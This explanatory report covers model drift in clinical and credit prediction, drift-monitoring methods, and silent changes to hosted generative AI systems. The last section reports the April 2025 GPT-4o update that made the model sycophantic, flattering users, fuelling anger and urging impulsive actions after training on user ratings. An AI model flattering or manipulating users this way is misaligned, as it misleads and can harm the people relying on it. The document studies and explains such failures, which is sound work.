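*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reported that model quality declined over time in 91% of the cases tested. None of these cases was a deployed system, so the figure is not the share of deployed AI systems that degrade.

The researchers tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, for a total of 128 pairs. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, measured its error then, and measured it again on data from a random later date. The ratio of the two errors shows how the model aged. They counted degradation in 91% of the pairs but state no cut-off for how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count.

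The 32 datasets also have limited variety, since 15 track flight delays at US airports and 11 track share prices, and such series tend to move together. All the models predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis.

On one dataset in Vela and colleagues' study, a neural network was accurate for a year and then broke down, while a simple linear model's accuracy held steady. Both models saw the same data, so the choice of model affects how long accuracy lasts. The study concludes that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. That goes too far if drift means any change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, because a fixed model's average error cannot rise without such a change. The researchers had screened out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but this would not have caught a slow change in how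 the outcome relates to the inputs. A hospital's chart of outcomes can therefore look steady while its model is failing.

### Deployed models over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It followed four models in clinical use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. The table shows how well each model ranks patients, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the usual name for the ranking probability described earlier. It also gives the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as real ones. When the slope is below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.

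| Model | AUROC before release | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In its first six months, the sepsis model ranked patients almost as well as before (AUROC 0.79), but its predicted risks were already inaccurate. By the later period, if two patients' predicted odds of sepsis differed tenfold, their actual odds differed only about fivefold.

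Kopanitsa then examined what accompanied the loss of calibration. For the sepsis model, the standardised association was −0.38 for missing inputs and −0.27 for late data, but only −0.04 for changes in patient demographics. The gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not finished. This suggests that much of what hospitals call drift may be closer to a data-feed problem. The evidence is limited because each model contributed at most two dozen monthly data points, and in so short a series two things that both change steadily will appear related. Kopanitsa presents the results as associations and warns against treating the rates of decline as universal.

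Williams and colleagues also found, in a simulation over a longer period, that a model's calibration worsened while its ranking of patients did not. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. But its average calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and its forecast of beds needed, which had been almost exact on the 2016–17 data, was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. With roughly 208 visits a day, an average error of under four percentage points per patient is enough to put the forecast off by that much. The worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major covid wave in early 2022.

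In a similar simulation using children's data, the model also became worse at ranking patients by likelihood of admission. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that an unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6.

Models can also lose accuracy much faster. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* describes models that use a chemical profile of bacteria to predict which antibiotics will fail. Their performance fell within 6 to 12 months, most clearly for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, possibly because the bacteria had changed.

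### Models that held up

The Indian retinal screening system is the best example of a deployed model whose accuracy seems to have lasted. By the time of the study it had screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues drew random samples of its images about once a quarter from 2019 to mid-2023, 4,537 in all, and had eye specialists grade them. The results were similar to those of earlier studies of the system. The researchers pooled all the years, so the average could hide a slow decline. They also kept only images on which all three graders reached agreement, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

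*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* goes back further, using data from intensive care in Hong Kong. It describes ten versions of a model that predicts death, each trained on a single year from 2008 to 2017 and tested on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, only 0.026 below the 0.878 of the version trained on 2017 data, which is a surprisingly small difference. But AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the Australian model shows that the ranking can stay good while the predicted risks become inaccurate.

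These two most plausibly share a stable link between input and answer. A bleeding vessel in a photograph means the same thing in 2023 as in 2019, and the screening system rejects the roughly one-fifth of photographs it can't read instead of guessing. Death is also an unambiguous outcome. Hospital admission, by contrast, is a decision that can change with policy and the number of free beds. Resistant bacteria evolve, and fraudsters can deliberately change their methods once a model starts to block them.

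The type of data a model uses does not fully explain how much accuracy it loses. Kopanitsa's scan-based model also uses images, but it had the largest fall in AUROC of the four. It predicts what will happen to a patient over the next 30 days, which depends on later care as well as on what the scan shows.

None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, and there are too few of them to settle it. If the explanation is right, the hospital's sepsis score is one of the kinds of model more likely to lose accuracy, because it depends on readings that staff have to enter in time and on a diagnosis that researchers infer from doctors' orders.

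## Detecting drift in predictive models

How soon the hospital notices that its sepsis score is losing accuracy depends mainly on whether it has ground truth, which here means a confirmed diagnosis for each patient. If so, it can measure the errors directly. Otherwise, it has to judge whether errors have become more common from the charts that go into the model and the scores that come out.

### Monitors that use outcomes

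The most direct way to monitor a model is to repeat its pre-release tests on each month's patients. A basic calibration check compares the sum of the predicted risks with the number of cases that occurred. In a small group, a mismatch is weak evidence of poor calibration. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender with 100 new customers whose average predicted risk of default over the next 12 months is 5%. Even with perfect calibration, there is about a 6% chance that nine or more of them would default. Calibration is still worth charting separately, because in the Australian admissions study it worsened while the ranking of patients did not.

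A control chart raises an alarm when such a figure moves further from its normal level than chance would usually explain. Suppose the hospital confirms 100 sepsis cases a month and the score normally catches 80% of them. Chance gives the monthly figure a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and a common rule puts the alarm line three standard deviations below the normal level, at 68%. If the true sensitivity falls to 74%, the figure for any one month has only about a 7% chance of falling below the line, so the hospital would wait more than a year on average for an alarm.

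A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 80 − xₜ − 3)

Here xₜ is the sensitivity in month t, in per cent, and 3 is an allowance for noise, set at half the fall the hospital wants to detect. The sum cannot go below zero, so a run of good months can't offset later bad ones. If sensitivity were exactly 74% every month, the sum would go 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and cross an alarm line of 13 in the fifth month. Real figures fluctuate, but the average wait is also about five months. With these settings, either chart would raise a false alarm only once in several decades. CUSUM is still slow to detect a fall smaller than its allowance. At a true sensitivity of 78%, the average wait would be about four years.

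*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) describes several related methods and notes that control-chart detectors catch abrupt changes quickly but detect gradual ones poorly. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) instead keeps a window of recent data that grows while old and new data are similar and shrinks when they differ. The main difficulty with window-based detectors is choosing the window length, because a short window reacts to noise and a long one delays the alarm.

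All these charts depend on outcomes, which can take time to arrive. A sepsis diagnosis may take days, but a loan's outcome can take a year, because the lender studied by du Pisanie and colleagues defines default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If its CUSUM chart needed five monthly results, the alarm would come about 17 months after the change, and the lender would have used the faulty model to approve loans throughout. Some outcomes never arrive, and in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report trouble with ground truth that is late, missing or altered by the organisation's own corrective action.

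### The population stability index

Banks therefore look for early signs in the data they already have. The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of customers with the mix at the time the model was built. The bank sorts customers into bins, such as income bands or ranges of the model's score, and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

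where e is the expected share of customers in a bin, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over all the bins. The index is zero if nothing has changed. Every bin that grows or shrinks adds a positive amount, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign.

The hospital could apply the index to three bands of its sepsis score:

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
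| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, so a value of 0.063 would not trigger an alert, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If the sepsis risks in the three bands are 1%, 3% and 10%, the hospital should now expect 43 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 34.

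The usual thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to Lewis, who coined the index's name in 1994. In an example, Lewis treated values below 0.10 as stable, values from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and higher values as a possible reason to rebuild the model. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss shifts. The thresholds also vary between sources. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* sets the threshold for a severe difference at 0.2.

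One problem is that a fixed threshold takes no account of sample size. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of cases. With ten bins and 50 cases that is 9/50, or 0.18, which is already in Lewis's "investigate" range. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting and counted how often the index reached 0.25. These are their results for ten bins:

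| | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 24% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate shift (true index 0.1) | 55% | 25% | 4% | 0.03% |

The first row is a serious criticism, since a bank with 50 borrowers would be told to rebuild a sound model about a quarter of the time. The second row is a weaker criticism than it looks, because with 500 cases the index settles near its true value of 0.1, which a threshold of 0.25 is supposed to let pass. But nobody has established that a shift of 0.1 is harmless and one of 0.25 is not.

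The meaning of an index value also depends on sample size. With 50 patients in three bands, an index of 0.063 or more would occur by chance about one time in five, but with 1,000 patients it would almost never occur by chance. A significance test accounts for sample size, but in a very large sample it flags differences too small to matter.

Potgieter and colleagues propose setting a tolerable shift in advance, for example 5 percentage points in any bin, and raising an alarm only when the data show a larger one. The alarm threshold depends on the number of cases and bins. If the risk within each bin stays the same, the average risk can change by at most the tolerance multiplied by the sum of the bins' risks. For bins with risks of 1%, 3% and 10%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points limits the change in average risk to 0.7 percentage points.

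### Watching the scores and estimating errors

An index for each input can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose 20% of patients have a high heart rate, 20% have high lactate, and the two signs are unrelated, so 4% of patients have both. If the two signs then always occurred together, 20% would have both. Five times as many patients would get the formula's top risk of 38%, but the index for each input would still be zero.

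The distribution of the scores would reveal this at once. Score monitoring also needs little data. A daily count of alerts per patient would have picked up the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic without any confirmed diagnoses. The average score alone can miss drift because, as du Pisanie and colleagues warn, one input may push risks up while another pushes them down. It is safer to compare the whole distribution and monitor the inputs too.

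With an additional assumption, the hospital can turn its alarm rate into an estimate of performance. Take the earlier score with a sensitivity s of 80% and a specificity c of 90%. If a share r of patients set off an alarm, the prevalence of sepsis must be

p = (r − (1 − c)) / (s − (1 − c))

An alarm rate of 11.4% gives an estimated prevalence of (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 2%. The hospital can then work out that only 14% of alarms are now right, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. A method called black box shift detection, which Nguyen and colleagues include in their comparisons, uses the same idea for any number of categories. It assumes a pure label shift, which leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. If either has changed, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if prevalence is 2% but specificity has fallen to 84.3%, the alarm rate would be 17% and the formula would give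 a prevalence of 10%.

A second approach estimates sensitivity by assuming that the predicted risks are accurate. If the score gives 100 patients a risk of 38% each and raises an alarm for all of them, the hospital should expect 38 true alarms. If it gives another 900 patients a risk of 1.8% each and raises no alarms, it should miss about 16 cases, for an estimated sensitivity of 70%. The estimate is only as accurate as the calibration, which was the first thing to deteriorate in several of the studies of ageing models.

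### Harmless shifts and too many tests

Many input shifts do no harm, so a monitor that compares inputs can correctly detect a change and still lead the team to spend a day investigating a model that works.

Testing many inputs adds alarms when nothing has changed. If the hospital tests 100 features every day at the 1% level, it should expect an average of one false alarm a day (100 × 0.01). If the tests are independent, 63% of days will have at least one. Epic's second version has 66 features, which would produce almost five false alarms a week. If two harmful shifts occur in a year and the 100-feature monitor catches both, they would account for two of roughly 367 alarms.

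The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.01% per feature, the hospital would get one false alarm every 100 days. But the tests would also become less sensitive, so a shift that the 1% test would catch on half of all days would trigger an alarm on only about one day in ten. Related features, such as heart rate and blood pressure, also tend to change together. Without the correction, the hospital would still average one false alarm a day, but the alarms would arrive in clusters, which look more convincing than a single alarm.

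In Naveed and colleagues' review, 15 sources report problems with thresholds and alert quality, and the review describes engineers who become desensitised to alarms. More sensitive settings often add manual work without improving the response.

### D3M and disagreement between models

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues published Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), a method meant to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. More than one model can usually fit the training data well. These models will agree on familiar cases but may disagree about patients unlike any in the training data. If disagreement rises after release, the deployed model may be handling cases for which the training data don't determine the answer.

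The method has three steps:

1. *Train.* The developers train a neural network whose last layer holds a probability distribution over possible scores for each patient instead of one fixed set. The average over that distribution gives the model's official prediction.
2. *Calibrate.* They draw a sample of, say, 200 patients from held-out data of the original kind. For these patients they generate 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and note the largest share of patients on which any set differs from the official predictions. They repeat this for 1,000 samples, which shows how high the maximum normally gets.
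3. *Deploy.* The monitor collects 200 new patients and calculates the same maximum. If only 5% of the calibration samples reached 12% disagreement and the new patients reach 17%, it raises an alarm.

The last two steps don't use correct answers, and the third doesn't need training data either. The third step is therefore useful to a hospital whose model was trained on another hospital's patient records, since it may not be allowed to keep those records for monitoring.

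Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for yes-or-no predictions, using an idealised version of the monitor that searches all sufficiently accurate models. They assume that the correct answer for each input stays the same and that the mix of inputs changes by no more than a set amount. If disagreement doesn't rise, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, and any excess shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement rises, the monitor will very probably detect it, given enough patients. It needs fewer patients when the base model is more accurate or the rise is larger. If the base model is poor, other models may already disagree with it on the old patients, so the maximum may not rise even when some models disagree more on the new ones. The detection rate then drops to about the false-alarm rate, however many patients the monitor collects.

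These guarantees are about disagreement, and their link to actual errors is weaker. The paper says that the two are equivalent if disagreement rises by at least twice the sum of the largest allowed change in the input mix and the model's error. This condition can't be met when the mix changes. If the mix changes by at most 10 percentage points, no group of patients can grow by more than 10 points, including the group on which two given models disagree, but the condition requires a rise of at least 20. More disagreement does mean that one of the models is wrong more often, but that could be the alternative rather than the deployed one. Experiments are needed to show whether D3M's alarms track real errors.

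The hospital experiment predicted death within 14 days from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with 900 features each. The researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year up to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the shift.

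The first result is more useful because D3M is meant to avoid raising alarms when a change is harmless. The second was an easy test, since the death rate was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older, and a simple count of patients' ages would have been enough to raise an alarm.

On three public datasets where performance was known to fall, D3M's detection rate depended heavily on the number of cases. For heart disease, the rate was 69% with 50 patients, with wide variation between runs, and 99% with 200. The researchers counted only runs whose false-alarm rate stayed below 10% on familiar data, a filter that a hospital could also apply by testing the monitor before release. But the researchers also chose the settings that best detected the known deterioration, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

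### Comparing distances instead

In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025) adapt a more traditional approach, statistical process control (the family of methods behind control charts), to data without outcomes. Their algorithm divides the training data, a reference set from the same period, and the new data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch. It reports drift if the two distances differ on average by more than chance allows, according to a paired t-test.

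The user can choose almost any measure of distance, including ones that compare all features together and so detect changes in how they combine. Batching makes these measures practical to compute. For the earth mover's distance, a common choice, computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of cases, so dividing 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 cuts the time for one comparison about 2,500-fold. The test assumes that the batches are independent and that there are enough of them for the average difference to follow a bell curve.

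| | D3M | Batched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an alarm | Alternative predictions disagree more than on familiar patients | New cases lie at a different distance from the training data than reference cases do |
| Models it suits | Neural networks with the special last layer | Any |
| Training data after release | Not needed | Needed |
| Harmless input shift | Often no alarm | Alarm, if the shift is large enough |
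| Evidence | Three public datasets and seven hospitals' records | Simulated data |

The second version of Epic's score is built from decision trees, so D3M would not work with it without a separate neural network. Tan and colleagues' method would work with it, but the hospital would need either Epic's training data or its own records from a period when it knew the score worked.

### The shift that leaves no trace in the inputs

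Neither method can detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose a new treatment halves deaths among patients whose charts look the same as before. A model that predicts death will overstate the risk twofold. A label-free monitor uses only the charts and whatever the model computes from them. These have the same distribution as before the treatment, so the probability of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate. A better algorithm or more patients can't change this, because the missing information is in the outcomes.

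Tan and colleagues say so explicitly. Titles in this field can suggest otherwise, because many papers use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. Tziouvaras and colleagues describe their two label-free detectors as working regardless of the type of drift. In one, the deployed model labels the new data with its own most confident predictions. A second model, first trained on the original data, is then trained on the newly labelled data, and a large enough difference in how well it fits the two sets triggers retraining. If the correct answers have changed but the inputs haven't, the deployed model will give the old answers, and the second model will learn them as easily as before.

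Their experiments didn't test that case. On wireless-network data, the detectors' F1 scores (which combine false alarms and missed drifts, with 1 as perfect) were between 0.80 and 1.00, up to 0.24 higher than the best older detector's. But the drift came from new categories, such as locations missing from the training data, which also changed the inputs.

Many concept shifts leave some trace in the input data, because a new treatment or disease usually changes who comes to hospital and which tests doctors order. Label-free monitors are therefore worth running, but they aren't enough on their own. Even a small monthly sample of confirmed outcomes can reveal shifts that these monitors miss.

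### What organisations use

Published practice strongly favours monitoring what is easy to observe. In Naveed and colleagues' review, changes in inputs and predictions are among the most frequently monitored properties, while only two of the 94 sources include monitoring for concept shift. For predictive models, the common tools are distances between distributions, statistical tests, fixed rules (such as a possible range for a lab value) and simple thresholds. Few sources include checks for failures within subgroups of users or patients. Since 39 of the sources are tool vendors' websites, these counts are better evidence of what monitoring is available than of how many organisations use it.

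Software usually detects drift and sends alerts, while people set the thresholds and look for the cause. Finding the cause is the most commonly mentioned difficulty, appearing in 31 of the 94 sources, and the review found few tools that help with it. Rao and colleagues likewise say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are still at an early stage.

### Responding to an alarm

The team first checks the data feed for new units, blank fields, late results and software updates, because this is quick and every later step depends on the feed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a scorecard treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up the whole population for its advertising, which adds one enquiry to everyone's record. The stability index rises, but the customers are no riskier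 than before. The remedy is to repair or exclude that input rather than build a new model.

If the data feed is sound, the team needs the correct answers, or labels, for some cases. A large fall in performance takes few labels to confirm. If 47% of alarms used to be correct and the hospital suspects the figure is now 14%, doctors can review 30 recent alarms. They would expect about 14 to be correct if nothing had changed, and about four if the suspicion were right. Missed cases are harder to find. In the silent trial of Epic's score, about 1.5% of patients without an alarm had sepsis, so reviewing 200 of their charts would find only about three cases. Naveed and colleagues recommend sampling both flagged and unflagged cases, with priority for uncertain and high-risk ones. The results also show whether the drift monitor's alarms correspond to real errors.

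When the model still ranks patients well but its risks are off, recalibration may be enough. A standard method fits two numbers, A and B, to recent outcomes:

new log-odds = A + B × old log-odds

The log-odds are the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk. A raises or lowers all the risks together, and B corrects predictions that are too extreme. With A = 0 and B = 0.69, the slope Kopanitsa found for the ageing sepsis model, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 82% and one of 2% becomes 6%. As long as B is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order of risk, so it can't repair a model that has become worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones. It changes which patients trigger an alert only if the hospital applies its threshold to the new risks.

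A model whose ranking has worsened needs retraining, which requires far more data. A month with 100 sepsis cases is little data for refitting a model with 66 features. Retraining on data from an unusual period, such as a covid wave, can produce a model that suits only that period. Recent records may also be incomplete. If a quarter of defaults happen within three months and a lender counts every other three-month-old loan as good, a true default rate of 5% will look like 1.25%, and the new model will greatly underestimate the risk of default. Faulty data feeds and outcomes altered by the model's own alerts can also distort the training data.

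Automatic retraining after every alarm is particularly risky for a team that gets one false alarm a day. It is safer to run the new model alongside the old one without acting on its predictions, compare the two on later patients with known outcomes, both overall and by subgroup, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. The monitors' reference data and thresholds also need review, because they were set for the old model. If the team resets them to the latest month each time, a slow decline can look like a series of small, acceptable changes.

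Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the model, at least temporarily, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Withdrawal makes most sense when errors could cause serious harm and nobody can yet explain them, provided that staff have another way to find patients at risk. The hospital can keep calculating the score without sending alerts, and use patient outcomes to decide whether to switch the alerts back on.

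## Unannounced changes in generative systems and how to detect them

A sepsis score usually loses accuracy because the hospital has changed while the model has stayed the same. The patient assistant can get worse even when nothing in the hospital changes, because its vendor or the company that hosts its model can alter it overnight and keep the old name. The hospital has to detect such changes and then measure whether patients are worse off, but the cheapest tools for detecting a change give almost no information about whether it does harm.

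### What can change under one name

To get a reply, the assistant's software sends the provider's servers a request that names a model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that this name covers the model's weights as well as hidden instructions, document retrieval, filters against misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. Providers update these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. The product built around the model adds more parts.

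| Part | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer | New training makes the model more flattering |
| System prompt (hidden instructions) | Developer, vendor or hospital | A new line tells the model to keep replies short |
| Effort setting (how much the model reasons before it answers) | Developer, vendor or hospital | The vendor lowers the default to speed up replies |
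| Retrieved documents | Vendor or hospital | A clinic uploads a new vaccination policy |
| Tools | Vendor or hospital | The booking system renames a field |
| Servers | Whoever hosts the model | Some requests go to machines with the wrong configuration |

The system prompt is the easiest part to alter because it is plain text. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

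Providers often offer two kinds of model name. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", points to a version that the provider can change at any time. A pinned version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", is supposed to point to the same model until the provider retires it. Ordinary software can be identified by a hash, which is computed from a file's contents and changes when they do. A pinned model name isn't computed from the model, so users have to trust the provider not to change the model behind it.

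Providers sometimes serve a different model under the same name. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. It announced the switch in its public changelog. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that they found the announcement after their monitor had raised an alarm.

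A provider can change the servers that run a pinned model even when the weights stay the same. OpenAI's replies include a system fingerprint, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprint observations over two months for six model names. None of the names, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough for an auditor to identify which system had been behind an earlier test. A new fingerprint means that last month's test results may have come from a different configuration, though it doesn't prove that the answers are different.

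### Three incidents

The best evidence of how such changes happen comes from three accounts that providers wrote afterwards, which together describe seven changes: OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025); Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covering August and September 2025; and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covering March and April 2026.

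| Change | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | ChatGPT's GPT-4o users, once the rollout finished on 25 April |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
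| Claude's software picks the wrong tokens | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Users who kept the new default, which most did |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code gets strict length limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Users of three Claude models |

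The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI could see a problem by the Sunday after the rollout. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It had also done well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group using the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the test users liked it. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same ratings, so the update could be expected to do well in it.

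**The infrastructure bugs.** Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared their load made a routing error much more common. Anthropic fixed the error on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

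A fault that affects few requests can be hard to detect from an average. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 95% of normal replies are acceptable, but only 45% of those from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of acceptable replies falls by 0.4 percentage points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester would need about 48,000 replies before the change and as many after it to detect this reliably. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the rate falls by 8 points, and about 200 replies before and 200 after are enough.

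The fault was more obvious to the people it affected because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One user could have a bad session while another noticed nothing. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the three bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely moved. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware. The token-selection bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and could depend on which operations had run before, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Engineers had also removed an earlier workaround that hid this bug, because they believed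 they had fixed the underlying problem.

In the first of the 2026 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic deliberately reduced how much the system reasoned and told users about it in the product. Its tests had found that less reasoning made Claude Code slightly less capable but much faster. Users preferred the earlier balance of capability and speed, and Anthropic restored it after 34 days.

The second change was a bug. To save money when a user returned to an idle session, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the agent no longer had the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, use by Anthropic's staff, and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

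The third change added an instruction to the prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no problem. When it later investigated, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

All three changes were in the Claude Code product. Anthropic states that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, was unaffected. Someone monitoring the model through the API would have correctly reported no change, even as Claude Code got worse. The hospital therefore needs to send at least some of its test messages through the assistant itself, as patients do.

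### The prime-number dispute

Researchers were already arguing in 2023 about how to measure such changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell sharply, from 98% to 2% according to the headline of a Fortune report, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023).

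*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay written in response, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. It reported that when 500 composite (non-prime) numbers were added, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The essay concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the test gave no evidence of a loss of ability.

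Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about half. But 84% is too high for a March version that always guessed "prime". The choice of composites probably explains this. The essay used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. About half of theirs were therefore even, and the March version could tell from the last digit that those weren't prime.

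The clearest change was that GPT-4 stopped reasoning step by step when prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. The step-by-step prompt had raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but made almost no difference in June because the model no longer followed it.

The essay's distinction between behaviour and ability is sound, but, as the essay acknowledges, it doesn't help a company whose product has stopped working. In another of the 2023 tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% (cited in *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). The newer version had started adding text around the code. Its programs may have been just as good, but software that ran them automatically would have crashed.

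### Tracking log probabilities

Tests with hundreds of questions are expensive to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues instead send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. They ignore that token and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Fine-tuning and most other changes to a model alter many weights at once, so they tend to shift these numbers even though the prompt is unrelated to the purpose of the change.

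Because of rounding error, the log probabilities vary a little between requests even when nothing has changed. The method therefore compares averages over, say, ten requests from each period:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is token i's average log probability in the earlier period, b̄ᵢ is its average in the later one, and n is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value on that list.

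Suppose there are three tokens, as in the "ask", "avoid", "take" example:

| Token | Earlier average | Later average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | −0.41 | −0.46 | 0.05 |
| avoid | −1.41 | −1.27 | 0.14 |
| take | −2.41 | −2.41 | 0.00 |

S is 0.19 / 3, or about 0.06. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. The software pools all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S, repeating the process many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.06 or more, a difference this large would occur about 0.3% of the time without a real change.

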